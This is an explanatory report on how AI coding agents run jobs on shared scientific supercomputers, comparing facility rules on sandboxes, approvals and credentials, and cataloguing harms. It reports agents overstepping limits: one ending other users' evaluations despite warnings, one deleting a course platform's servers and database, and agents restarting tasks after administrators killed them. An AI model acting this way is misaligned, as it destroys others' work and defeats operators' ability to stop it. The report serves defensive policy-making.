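# Safeguards for AI agents on shared scientific supercomputers

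## How does an AI agent come to run jobs on a shared supercomputer?

A supercomputer is a large group of computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network so that many of them can work on one calculation at once. Scientists use supercomputers to simulate reactors, proteins, weather and other things too big for an ordinary computer to handle, and increasingly to train AI models. Hardly any research group could afford its own, so organisations called facilities run supercomputers for many outside projects, and thousands of researchers may share one machine. In the United States, the best-known facilities belong to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. They run Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora and Polaris at Argonne near Chicago, and Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California.

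Until recently, a person typed the commands on a shared supercomputer or wrote the script that contained them. Now a researcher can describe a simulation in plain English and have an AI agent write the files, submit the job and collect the output. The agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to run commands, read the results and choose what to run next. It usually acts under the researcher's account and with the researcher's permissions, which causes most of the difficulty in safeguarding the machine.

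### The shared machine

According to the *Frontier User Guide* from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), Frontier has 17 login nodes and 9,856 compute nodes, each compute node with a 64-core processor and four graphics accelerators. Users connect to a random login node, where they edit files, compile programs and submit work. Many people share each login node, so OLCF tells users never to start parallel jobs there. The heavy computing happens on the compute nodes, and a program called the scheduler controls which nodes each user gets and when. Frontier and Perlmutter use Slurm as their scheduler. Polaris uses PBS, which does the same work with different commands.

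Both kinds of node share file systems. Frontier's main one, Orion, holds 679 petabytes. Each member of a project has a private directory there and can read and change a directory shared by the whole project. Every user of the machine can also read a third directory, which is for sharing between projects.

Supercomputing centers grant computing time to projects, not individuals. The researcher responsible for a project, called the principal investigator, obtains a set amount of computing time, called an allocation, and approves the colleagues who may use it. Each colleague has a personal account, which can belong to several projects. Computing time is commonly measured in node-hours, where one node-hour is the use of one compute node for one hour. According to the Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Running Jobs*, the center deducts the number of nodes a job used multiplied by the hours it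 ran, with a higher or lower rate for special queues.

Staff cannot follow individual users closely. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, UK, had about 850 projects and 3,800 users in July 2026, according to *Agentic Ops* by Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues. That is more than 100 users for every member of the team.

### The agent and its harness

NERSC describes coding agents as programs that combine a language model with tools that let the model act. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a command. The harness runs the command, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and sends the output back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. The model often runs on an AI company's servers, while the harness runs wherever the user started it. Claude Code,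 Codex, Gemini CLI and opencode are common harnesses.

A general-purpose model has general knowledge of supercomputers but little reliable knowledge of any particular one. NERSC warns that agents invent scheduler options, guess the names of software modules and confuse work meant for login nodes with work meant for compute nodes. To reduce such mistakes, Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, puts files of local facts on the nodes of its Negishi cluster for harnesses to load. Purdue RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Negishi* shows that these files describe the queues and file systems and list what is prohibited. Because the files are only text for the model to read, they make mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out.

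### One request, from prompt to charge

Suppose a chemist starts a harness in a directory that holds a working simulation and types "run this simulation at three temperatures". The chemist hasn't said which temperatures to use, how many nodes to request, for how long, or which project's allocation to use. The agent can ask, or it can read the input files, find an old script and decide all of this itself.

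Say it picks 280, 300 and 320 kelvin and writes three job scripts. The one for 300 kelvin might look like this:

```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --account=chem042
#SBATCH --nodes=2
#SBATCH --time=03:00:00
#SBATCH --job-name=melt_300K
srun ./simulate --temperature 300 --out run_300K
```

The `#SBATCH` lines are requests to Slurm. They specify the project whose computing allocation the job will use, the number of nodes (two) and the time limit (three hours). The last line starts the simulation.

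The agent submits a script by running the command `sbatch`. Depending on the harness, the chemist may be able to approve or reject the command before it runs. According to NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter*, Claude Code's default mode requires approval for any command that modifies the system, while its most permissive mode never requires approval.

Slurm returns a number for each job and holds the jobs in a queue until nodes are free. According to the Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC), the wait may be minutes or days, depending on how busy the system is and how much the job requests. Slurm then runs each script on its compute nodes under the chemist's account. By default, Slurm writes the log file to the directory from which the agent submitted the job, and the script determines where the results go. If each run takes an hour and a half, the charge under the Texas rule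 is 3 jobs × 2 nodes × 1.5 hours, or 9 node-hours.

The agent can then query Slurm's accounting records with the `sacct` command, read the logs and plot the results. If the run at 320 kelvin crashed, the agent can change the script and resubmit the job, which uses more of the project's computing time.

Slurm's records hold much less than this. The `sacct` query that NERSC suggests for a failed job returns the job's number, name, partition (the group of nodes it ran on), project, resources, final state, exit code and running time. None of those fields shows whether the chemist or the model chose the temperature. Purdue RCAC states the consequence in its instructions to agents: whatever an agent does on Negishi counts as the user's own act and comes out of the user's allocation.

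Agents have already carried out all these steps on real machines. *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) describes a demonstration from an April 2026 hackathon in which a researcher typed "run MNIST training on Polaris". MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and training a network on it is a beginner's exercise. Claude Code wrote the training program and the job script, logged in, moved the files, submitted the job, monitored it and reported back. This took under two minutes, including 14.3 seconds of training. The job must have spent little time in the queue to finish that quickly, so the demonstration is better evidence about the connections between the systems than about research.

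Another demonstration from the same event was closer to ordinary scientific work. An agent moved a code named MATEY from Frontier to Polaris, got past six runtime errors, built the software environment and ran a training workload in 55 minutes, without human intervention. Corley also reported that agents at the hackathon confused stalled jobs with running ones. The organisers picked these demonstrations to show the system working, so the demonstrations are evidence that an agent can do this, but not of how often it succeeds.

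### Where the agent runs

The chemist's agent could have reached the machine in several ways, and the choice affects what the facility can see and stop.

The simplest way is to start the harness on a login node. NERSC accepts this in most cases, as long as the agent runs nothing long or heavy there. TACC, the Texas centre, is stricter. A May 2026 notice in its *Frontera User Guide* strongly recommends using a compute node for all AI-assisted tasks. Either way, the harness runs on the facility's own hardware, so staff can find it among the running processes and limit it. NERSC has begun to deploy safeguards across its system against troublesome behaviour by coding agents.

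A researcher can instead keep the harness on a laptop and let it send commands over SSH, the standard encrypted way to work on a distant machine. Facilities give different advice about this. Purdue RCAC recommends it for Negishi, using the centre's own MCP servers, which are programs that offer agents tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. NERSC warns that an agent connecting through an SSH tool "appears as you the user" and that its safeguards do not apply to such an agent. For people who prefer a desktop window, NERSC recommends a version of Claude Code that shows the window on the laptop and runs the agent process on Perlmutter. The two centres may disagree less than they seem to, because Purdue's route uses software that the centre supplies, whereas NERSC's warning covers any SSH connection.

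An agent can also submit jobs without a terminal. Argonne's facility, ALCF, offers a programming interface, a set of web addresses that accept structured requests from other programs. A job request contains the program to run and its arguments, the number of nodes, the duration, the queue and the project to charge. Other requests check or cancel a job, list a project's allocations and, for some users, read or delete files. Each job request includes a token, a temporary credential that the user obtains by logging in. The interface is narrower in form than a terminal, but an agent that can send job requests can still run almost anything that its user could run on a compute node. The program in ALCF's own example is `/bin/bash`, a general command shell, which receives the commands to run as text.

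Facility staff also run their own agents for other purposes. In July 2026 Gilham and colleagues were testing one at Isambard-AI that drafts first replies to support requests and submits no simulations. One model summarises the request, the agent searches old tickets and documentation for background, and a person checks the reply, at least at first. The team also plans to pair administrators with agents for safeguards and cybersecurity. An agent with an administrator's rights could reach far more than one user's files and jobs.

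### The Genesis Mission and the American Science Cloud

This use of agents is now federal policy in the United States. On 24 November 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort under the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The order calls for one platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with AI agents to "explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes, and automate workflows". It gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific challenge.

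That platform is built on the American Science Cloud, which is mostly a layer of common services over existing machines. ORNL's project record, *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery*, describes a design that "federates rather than centralizes". According to Lockwood's *American Science Cloud*, the government had set aside $40 million for the project four months before it announced Genesis, which then adopted the project as its infrastructure.

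On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy announced awards to 278 teams from 342 institutions and showed the Genesis Mission platform in a pre-recorded video at an event in Washington, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). By 8 October the first year's total was 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The same day, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion.

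These figures cover awards and promised access, not agents or the jobs that agents submitted. FedScoop reported in July that the teams "will gain access", and American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* restricts entry to teams in the mission's first phase that are approved for one service, the Model Access Gateway.

That gateway gives approved teams a single entrance to language models and MCP servers, and it includes a chat window. The FAQ lists agentic workflows among the things the gateway provides, but American Science Cloud's page for the service, *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, describes them as "planned but not yet active" in a copy from late October 2026. The service's page is probably the better guide because it is more specific.

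The common programming interface for jobs is further along. It comes from an earlier programme, the Integrated Research Infrastructure, and ALCF's interface is one version of it. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) listed remote job submission at NERSC, Oak Ridge and Argonne as available in May 2026, with access still limited to the department's laboratories. American Science Cloud's *IRI-API* describes the interface as open to early users, and to a facility's ordinary users once that facility has released it. Argonne has released it to everyone who can log in there.

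Other parts are mostly still plans. The catalogue entry for American Science Cloud's *AmSC Inference Engine* is a placeholder with the status "TBD". The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes plans for infrastructure that will sustain hundreds of agents on long scientific tasks. Agents that run jobs today mostly use ordinary user accounts and the facilities' own interfaces. So far the new platform has mainly given more people access to models.

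### Frameworks for larger groups of agents

A ready-made harness is enough for one researcher with one request, and often the task needs less. The Department of Energy advises Genesis teams to use the simplest option that works and to reserve agents for work that needs tools, adaptation, memory, long running times or coordination between several components.

For this kind of work, developers use agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents and connecting them to one another. The Genesis Mission offers a Common Agentic Framework, which bundles several tools. One of them, Academy, is for agents that keep their own state between tasks and run on several machines at once. Its developers say it scales from one agent to millions. The mission's working group on agents also lists URSA, MADA and BANYAN as valid choices, along with commercial products such as OpenAI's Agents SDK,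 and advises against requiring any single framework. A facility should therefore expect to host many kinds of agent software at the same time. Gilham and colleagues report that this is already happening at Isambard-AI, where users install whichever agents they like and new versions appear too fast for staff to support a central copy.

Academy is in use, at least on a small scale. At the April hackathon, one team used Academy to rebuild an agent that answers questions about a Berkeley X-ray source and deployed it to Polaris in an afternoon. Corley also reported a much larger test of the models behind such agents. The open model Llama 3.3 70B ran on 2,048 nodes of Aurora for 35 minutes, or about 1,200 node-hours, and processed 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models work with). When an agent's model runs on the supercomputer, the agent uses computing time even before it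 submits a simulation.

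## What do facility rules allow an agent to do?

An agent working under a researcher's account is subject to every rule the researcher accepted to get that account. Most of those rules are older than AI agents and don't mention them. Some facilities have since published rules or advice about agents, and nearly all of these hold the user responsible for whatever the agent does. The facilities differ on how much an agent may do without supervision, and the University of Arizona forbids a way of working that NERSC encourages.

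### Rules that bind an agent through its user

Oak Ridge's rules are strict and contain nothing about agents. Under OLCF's *Computing Policy*, which every user and principal investigator must accept, only the person named in the application may use an account. Users log in with a PIN and a one-time code from a personal token, and may not share the account or token. If OLCF finds evidence that more than one person is using an account, it disables the account immediately.

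Work must also stay within the approved project's scope. A chemist with an allocation for melting simulations can't let an agent use leftover node-hours for other work. OLCF bans national security information from its systems, including anything on the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and its ordinary research systems are not supposed to hold personally identifiable information. Users and principal investigators are "strictly responsible for knowing" whether their project generates prohibited data. An agent that collects files unattended could put its user in breach before the user has seen them.

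NERSC's binding policy, last revised on 1 January 2019, is similar, except that the NERSC director can permit account sharing in writing. It bans export-controlled data, personally identifiable information and protected health information.

OLCF's policy is much older than that. An archived copy of its policy guide from 2013 already shows the computing policy with its present version number, 12.10. Some of the wording fits agents badly. The policy prohibits unauthorised actions to "intentionally modify or delete" data, and users may not "deliberately" interfere with one another. If the chemist's agent misreads a path and deletes a colleague's files, the chemist didn't intend the deletion, so these rules don't cover it. The agent isn't a second person using the account, either. A general clause that makes users accountable for their actions does cover accidents, but it leaves open whether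 an agent's action counts as its user's.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) explains that a supercomputer verifies who the user is and what they may access, but does not keep checking whether a series of actions still serves the user's task.

Principal investigators have their own duties, which grew at Argonne in 2026. Users there accept ALCF's *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory's Information Technology Access Agreement* (2026) in addition to the laboratory's general agreement. The January version has six points. Users need a passcode token to log in over SSH, there are no group accounts, and users may not share accounts or tokens. They must also secure the computers they connect from, report suspicious activity and follow ALCF's other policies.

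On 18 May, ALCF issued a new version that kept the same six points and added a paragraph on principal investigators. A project's principal investigator, or a proxy, is now "responsible for the oversight and management of all users" on the project and must make sure they follow the rules. ALCF also added that users keep their individual obligations and that it may change the policies without notice.

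Neither version mentions agents, but the May change is relevant to them. ALCF's *Account Sponsorship & Retention Policy* already made principal investigators responsible for the applicants they approved and included a warning not to "rubber stamp" applications. That duty mainly concerns who gets an account, whereas the new paragraph also covers what people do with it. If an agent's actions count as its user's, the wording suggests that a principal investigator must now also ensure that the agents of everyone on the project follow the rules. The addendum gives principal investigators no way to find out who uses an agent.

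Argonne does address agents in the ALCF's undated *AI Guidance*, which allows them, offers no support for them and recommends running them on compute nodes. It also warns users to test connections to other Argonne systems before an agent starts retrying them in a loop. Repeated failures can get SSH connections blocked for the login node, which other people share.

### Rules written for agents

Seven other pages or sets of pages are more detailed, though they do not all have the same force.

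The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is binding. Staff can stop an agent immediately, and users can lose access to the machines for repeated or significant violations. The university's companion page, *Agentic AI*, summarizes what the policy permits and prohibits.

The terms of use for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, bind every user (LUMI, 2026, version 2.0 of 10 February). LUMI's *AI agent guide* applies those terms to agents and adds practical recommendations. In its announcement, LUMI called this material required reading for anyone who uses an agent there.

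At Purdue, RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* sets out rules for agents under the university's existing policies, while its *Best Practices & Limitations* gives advice. NERSC describes its page on coding agents as general guidance but requires agents to comply with its binding policy. The page is undated and cites a slide deck, probably from a talk that NERSC (2026) gave on 16 April.

*Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, offers recommended practices. Wisconsin's Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) labels its recommendations a first draft. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), last updated on 16 July, describes settings and checks for Claude Code and Codex that the University of Southern California's computing centre, CARC, has installed on its clusters.

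| Facility | Force and date | On a login node? | Submit jobs? | Work unattended? | Start other agents? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | Guidance, undated; binding policy from 2019 | Yes, for small programs | No specific rule | Without approvals only in isolation, such as a container | Yes, for narrow tasks | The user |
| LUMI | Guide, undated; binding terms from February 2026 | Yes, but staff may stop disruptive processes | Yes, if the user verifies the settings | Advises against it | Advises against running more than one agent | The user |
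| University of Arizona | Binding, undated | No heavy or sustained work | Only with the user's explicit approval | No | Not autonomously | The user |
| RCAC (Purdue) | Rules and advice, undated | Yes, for light work | Yes, with a time limit | Advises against unattended job submission | No specific rule | The user |
| NCAR | Advice, undated | Yes, for light work | After the user reviews the script | Advises against automatic approval | No specific rule | The user |
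| CHTC (Wisconsin) | Draft advice, undated | Yes, for light work | No specific rule | Not for long periods | No specific rule | The user |
| CARC (USC) | Installed controls, July 2026 | Yes, but software blocks heavy work | After the user answers a prompt | No specific rule, but submission waits for the user | No specific rule | Not stated; the agent runs under the user's account |

Six of the seven explicitly make the user responsible for what an agent does. CHTC says that "the agent did it" doesn't remove responsibility for lost data, exposed credentials or an overloaded scheduler. LUMI users are also liable for damage and costs that result from breaking its terms, even after their account has closed.

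Most of these centres let agents do the same light work on login nodes as people. A few others are stricter. *HPC Good Conduct*, from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, tells users that agents are "no longer appropriate" on login nodes because they often use enough resources to slow the nodes down. FASRC (2026), Harvard's research computing group, tells users in rules dated 8 July 2026 to limit the number of agents on login nodes.

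"Light" is hard to judge, because commands that are trivial on a laptop may not be light on a shared machine. NCAR gives the example of an agent that searches the whole file tree to get oriented. The search sends so many requests to the servers that track files that it can slow the file system for everyone. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that login nodes and job queues were designed around human working speeds, while agents interact with a facility far more often and in smaller steps.

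A draft of LUMI's *AI agent guide* bars tools from querying Slurm every few seconds, since this can make the scheduler slow or unresponsive for everybody. LUMI has had such accidents and has temporarily blocked users until they could prove that they had fixed their tools. The draft doesn't attribute these accidents to AI agents. The published guide warns against aggressive queries but leaves out the time limit.

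The facilities give much less guidance on agents that start other agents. NERSC encourages this for narrow tasks, such as exploring a codebase without permission to change it, and thinks it can make the work easier to audit. Arizona prohibits agents from creating and directing subagents autonomously. LUMI advises against running more than one agent, but it isn't clear whether a subagent started within the same session counts as a second one. The other four facilities have no specific rule.

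### Why NERSC and Arizona disagree

The rules at NERSC and Arizona differ the most. NERSC permits agents as "user-directed development assistants" and recommends technical limits on what they can access. Arizona prohibits an agent from submitting a job or running a system command unless the user has explicitly approved the action.

Much of the disagreement between facilities is about whether agents may work in loops. University of Arizona policy bans "autonomous AI workflows", in which an AI system keeps acting without individual human approval until it meets a goal or condition set by the user. Its first example is an agent that repeatedly modifies code, runs it and evaluates the results, which is how coding agents ordinarily work. NERSC, by contrast, advises users to give an agent tests it can run itself, because a model that can inspect its result can often fix its own mistakes.

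Arizona gives several reasons for the ban. An agent may do things its user didn't intend, start large numbers of jobs, use resources unexpectedly or delete data. A badly written script can do all of that too. Arizona's other reasons are more specific to agents. Their behaviour may be probabilistic, staff may struggle to reconstruct it after an incident, and agents may get around safeguards. Arizona therefore does not accept instructions in a prompt as human oversight.

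The policy does not restrict conventional machine learning. Researchers may still run language models as ordinary workloads and use coding assistants that suggest or edit code under supervision. The agent rules apply once a model can execute commands or act independently on the system.

NERSC recommends a sandbox, in which an agent can do routine work freely but must stop and ask before it goes outside. Its reasoning is that users stop paying attention when an agent asks for approval too often, which makes the approvals meaningless, but an agent with no restrictions can do damage faster than a person can step in. The usual setting on Perlmutter lets the agent write only in its working directory, although it can still read everything its user can. For work without any approval prompts, NERSC suggests a container with no network access and read-only access to shared data.

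Neither centre trusts written instructions alone to make an agent behave well, and both allow an agent whose user reviews each command. They disagree about an agent that works alone inside a sandbox, for which Arizona makes no exception. A sandbox would address Arizona's concern about deleted files, but it would do little to help reconstruct what happened, because restricting an agent's actions doesn't record why the agent took them. Arizona's alternative relies on users reading the commands they approve, which they may not do.

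NERSC's approach also requires working sandboxes, which not every centre has. Purdue's RCAC warns in *On the Cluster (Login Nodes)* that the sandboxes built into common harnesses are often unavailable on its shared login nodes. Containers don't help much there either, because Purdue's standard setup gives them write access to the user's real files. A centre without reliable sandboxes has a stronger case for banning unsupervised agents, though Arizona does not give this as a reason for its ban. Neither Arizona nor NERSC reports how often agents have caused trouble on its machines, so it's hard to tell whether Arizona is too strict or NERSC too permissive.

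Purdue chose to allow agents. Its computing centre, RCAC, describes its position as "proactive engagement, not prohibition". It argues that researchers already use these tools and that its files of local facts make the tools' output more reliable. In the talk *Hello Computer*, Purdue staff member Lentner (2026) offered the working hypothesis that agents are "mostly harmless" if the centre shapes the information they get.

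Purdue no longer publishes or deploys permission settings for agents. RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that a system-wide file does not reliably control software that users install themselves. Users now have to choose their own settings. Purdue's rules page still refers to published settings that deny the most dangerous operations, so a user who read only that page could expect a safeguard that is no longer there.

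### An agent hosted by an outside company

Suppose the chemist uses a coding service that runs on a company's servers, and uploads an SSH key so that the service can log in to the supercomputer. LUMI has the clearest rules on this. Its terms forbid users to share credentials, and under its guide, a user breaks that rule by giving access to an agent that runs on a system the user does not control. The guide's examples include Replit, an online programming environment, and the web version of Claude.

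The rule also applies to access through an MCP server. A user may not start one on LUMI and let an agent hosted elsewhere run commands through it. But the user may run an agent on their own workstation, even if SSH keys are stored there, and connect it to an MCP server on LUMI.

The deciding factor is where the harness runs. When Claude Code runs on a laptop, a model on a company's servers chooses the commands, but the key stays on the user's machine and the user can stop the process. According to the draft of LUMI's guide, letting a third party start work under a user's account counts as sharing credentials, even if the third party connects through a tunnel and never receives a password, because the user does not completely control what it does. A program on LUMI that fetches data from outside doesn't break the rule, although the user is responsible for anything malicious it brings in.

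LUMI's rule could exclude academic services as well as commercial ones. *Diamond Agent* (2026) presents a service in which one agent operates several supercomputers through connections the user has authorised. The rule appears to exclude such a service if anyone other than the user hosts it, including a university.

Other facilities leave more to interpretation:

- OLCF forbids sharing accounts or tokens with "anyone", which would seem to include a company.
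- ALCF forbids sharing accounts and passcode tokens and doesn't specify with whom.
- NERSC says that users may not share passwords with "any other person" or accounts with "others". It doesn't explain whether a company's automated service is either of these.
- University of Arizona rules prohibit giving an agent credentials in a way that "unnecessarily exposes or transfers control" of them. A user could argue that a hosted agent makes the transfer necessary.
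- RCAC tells users never to paste private keys into an agent's prompt or context. A service might store the key separately, where the model never sees it, and the rule doesn't cover that.

None of these five addresses a hosted agent that can start work without holding a key at all.

### An agent that resubmits failed jobs overnight

Suppose the chemist's simulation at 320 kelvin crashes, and before going home the chemist tells the agent to fix the script and resubmit the job until it works. If every attempt runs for ten minutes on two nodes before failing, and the queue has no wait, eight hours of attempts will use 16 node-hours. On 200 nodes they would use 1,600. RCAC warns that a loop resubmitting a failing GPU job can use up an allocation in hours.

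Arizona's examples of banned workflows include resubmitting jobs based on earlier results and changing resource requests before trying again. NCAR advises users to turn off automatic approval on shared systems and review proposed job scripts, which has nearly the same effect. At USC, CARC installed software controls that ask the user before each submission, so an agent left running overnight would have to wait for the user to return. These controls cover the supported versions of the harnesses, but CARC acknowledges that users can install their own copy of Codex.

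Purdue, LUMI and Wisconsin's CHTC have weaker restrictions. Purdue advises users not to let agents submit jobs unattended. LUMI tells users to monitor agents actively and not to rely on long unsupervised sessions, and CHTC warns against leaving agents unattended for long periods, but neither specifies a time limit. A user who ignored this advice might not break any explicit rule until the agent disrupted the system.

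NERSC's guidance is ambiguous on this point. It says that the goal isn't to let a model work unsupervised, yet it explains how to run one in a container without approval prompts. It has no specific rule on whether such an agent may submit or resubmit jobs. The Oak Ridge and Argonne rules don't forbid the loop as long as it stays within the approved project and ordinary job limits, though the user would be accountable for it.

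The chemist could instead ask the agent to write a script that retries the job three times, then read the script and submit it personally. Arizona's ban covers AI systems that decide on repeated actions, so it doesn't appear to cover a fixed script. The script would also resubmit failed jobs without further approval, but the chemist would know beforehand what it could do.

Running the agent itself inside a batch job is different, because it would be making decisions unattended. NCAR advises against using its batch submission command to run an agent in automatic mode. Most of the other pages recommend compute nodes for heavy work but don't discuss running an agent there unattended.

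### One agent for a whole research group

A research group might want one agent that all ten members can message. The simplest way is to run it under one member's account, but the other nine would then be using that account through the agent. This appears to break OLCF's rule that an account is for one named person, and ALCF's ban on group and shared accounts. Neither policy mentions requests that pass through an agent, so a group could argue that only the account holder is using the machine. That argument would be risky at OLCF, which disables an account immediately when there is evidence of a second user.

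NERSC is the exception, because its director can give written permission to share accounts. The policy has no criteria for when the director should do this, and it doesn't mention agents.

The group could instead give the agent a separate credential for each member and run it on a laboratory server. LUMI's guide seems to rule this out too, since it treats any system other than the user's workstation or LUMI itself as a third party. At other facilities, the members would at least have to consider whether they were sharing their credentials with the server's administrators.

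The principal investigator can't easily solve the problem by adding the agent as a project member, because the identity checks at Argonne and LUMI assume that the applicant is a human being. At Argonne, the person who approves an account confirms that the applicant is who they claim to be. LUMI makes the principal investigator responsible for vetting each user's identity.

Running a separate copy under each member's own account is safer. The copies can share an instruction file, which NCAR recommends for projects. The group may still have to check whose account with the AI company it is using. FASRC tells Harvard's users that university policy prohibits using personal accounts or personal API keys (the credentials software uses to access a company's models) for work on FASRC's cluster.

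If a group shares an agent anyway, the rules don't specify how to divide the blame for any harm. For example, a student's careless request might lead an agent running under a postdoc's account to delete another project's data. The postdoc would be responsible for the account, and at Argonne the principal investigator would be responsible for supervising them both. None of the texts defines the student's responsibility.

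## What harm can an agent do with its user's permissions?

Suppose the chemist's agent is clearing up after the melting simulations and deletes a directory that a colleague still needs. The chemist's account has permission to delete it, so the file system carries out the command without checking whether the chemist asked for the deletion.

An agent's user chooses a task and leaves the commands to the model, whereas people who type their own commands have at least chosen them, even when they delete the wrong directory. The model may misjudge what the task requires, or text it reads while working may redirect it. Facilities have recorded a few events that look like misjudgement, but the evidence about redirection comes from theory and staged tests.

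### Mistakes that slow the machine for other people

An agent that starts heavy work on a login node takes processor time and memory from everyone else logged in there, and they may notice within seconds. According to a draft of LUMI's agent guide, tens of people share a login node, and over 100 at the busiest times, which leaves each about one processor core and 10 GB of memory. Koch (2026), in *Research Computing Facilitation*, reported that agents were adding to the load on login nodes at Wisconsin's CHTC. The agents lack information about local rules and make it harder to see what is running.

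The most precise record of such harm is in the documentation for Discoverer+, a GPU cluster in Bulgaria. One user kept a Claude Code session open on the login node until it held 4.23 GB of memory, slightly over the 4 GB at which the node begins to slow a user down. Linux then made the session wait for memory. The load average, which counts processes that are running or stuck waiting, reached 40.85 on a machine that can run 32 threads at once, and had been near 40 for well over 15 minutes.

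The session's owner was probably the only person affected, although Discoverer describes this as a badly overloaded machine. The load came more from waiting than from computing, the memory limit applies to each user separately, and the same printout shows only one person logged in.

At Isambard-AI, Gilham and colleagues found as many as 477 copies of `ps`, a small program that lists running processes, overwhelming a login node. They also found agents that restarted their tasks as soon as staff killed them, which made problems hard to isolate. An agent instructed to keep a task running may treat an administrator's intervention as another crash and restart the task.

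Excessive queries to the scheduler affect everyone on the machine, because all users share it. Gilham and colleagues saw several processes running `squeue`, the command that lists queued jobs, ten times a second. One process at that rate makes 36,000 queries an hour. Their talk was about agents, but in this part they didn't say whether agents or ordinary scripts were responsible.

The same doubt applies to the users LUMI blocked after their tools overloaded Slurm, since a short script without AI could have done the same damage.

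An overloaded scheduler can appear to users to have stopped running. FAS Research Computing's *Slurm performance issues* describes a fault at Harvard in early 2025 in which the scheduler, under high load, ignored incoming requests to prioritize scheduling jobs. Harvard's staff traced that period's problems to faults in Slurm and one of its new features, and didn't mention agents.

Runaway job submissions can have a similar effect. In the talk *YOL-No*, Ross (2026), a member of CHTC's staff, gave the example of an agent that submits 10,000 jobs separately because its user said "run at scale". Ross presented this as something the staff feared, not as an actual incident.

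A similar incident occurred at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, in August 2026, when more than 9,000 concurrent submissions overwhelmed Slurm over a weekend and left jobs stuck in the queue. Ballantine (2026) told users in *chip SLURM Job Queueing Issue* that no jobs were lost, but staff had to intervene to get them scheduled. Ballantine didn't say who or what had made the submissions.

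Even when the scheduler can handle the load, unwanted jobs use up the project's allocation. This leaves the chemist's colleagues with less computing time, and they may not find out until they try to run something themselves. NCAR warns that an assistant can use up computing time and fill storage without its user noticing. The damage usually takes hours rather than seconds, because the jobs have to wait for nodes and then run.

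Several facilities recommend running the agent on a compute node, which protects people using the login node but can be expensive for the project. Discoverer+ charges for memory as well as GPUs. An agent that reserves 4 GB of memory and no GPU costs as much per minute as the basic charge for a GPU, even when the agent is idle. Discoverer calculates that 98 hours of this would use about 5,880 billing units, although most projects there can't run a job for more than two hours.

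Searching a whole file system can slow it for everyone. At Isambard-AI, too, Gilham and colleagues saw several such searches overload the server that keeps track of files. The searches used ripgrep, which NCAR says assistants often use to find their way around. Agents could therefore plausibly have run the searches, though Gilham and colleagues don't attribute them to agents in their talk.

Creating too many files can do more harm than searching them. Isambard-AI's file system can hold only a fixed number of files, however much space is free, and it reached that limit. One user had accumulated about a billion files averaging 60 kB, and several other projects had more than 100 million each. Staff imposed quotas and asked users to delete files. Gilham and colleagues blamed gaps in the user's understanding and in the facility's tools and safeguards. They didn't attribute the files to an agent,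 but the episode shows how much one ordinary account can affect a whole machine.

An agent has also stopped other people's work on shared hardware, although this happened at an AI company. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview describes how a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation on a server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model ended every other user's similar evaluations as well.

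Slurm normally lets ordinary users cancel only their own jobs, so the same mistake at a facility would usually destroy only that user's work, unless the agent had administrator rights.

### Mistakes that lose or expose data

Deletion takes effect immediately, and the people affected are often the user's closest colleagues, because project members can usually change each other's files in the shared directory. An agent can also expose files. NCAR warns that an assistant may loosen permissions to get something working, which may let people outside the project read or change the files.

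Unix permissions don't always protect one project's files from another project's users either. The Center for Advanced Research Computing (CARC) at the University of Southern California blocks an agent's destructive commands against another group's directory even when the permissions would allow them.

Recovering lost files depends on backups, and the LUMI facility tells users that its file systems have none. Most facilities hold the user responsible, but that doesn't restore a colleague's only copy of a file. An overwritten file can be worse than a missing one, because the colleague may keep using it without knowing it has changed.

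None of the guides that warn about deletion describes a case of it. Koch's talk mentions "some disasters" with agent-written code and commands but gives no details. Finding a documented deletion requires looking outside science.

On 26 February 2026, a Claude Code agent working on behalf of the developer Alexey Grigorev deleted the network, servers, database and automated snapshots of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1424*). The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a file that records what it manages, and an outdated copy of that file was in place when the agent ran a command to destroy infrastructure. The deletion put two and a half years of data at risk, but Amazon's cloud service later restored a snapshot.

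The agent's valid credentials let it run a command that nobody wanted, and it was wrong about what the command would affect. A research agent on a supercomputer could make the same mistake if it relied on an old list of directories that are safe to delete.

The comparison is limited because an ordinary user of a supercomputer can't remove its network or scheduler, and usually can't access other users' private files. DataTalks.Club also had a cloud provider that could recover its data, while a research group without backups may not be able to recover its own. One incident also doesn't show how often agents delete things.

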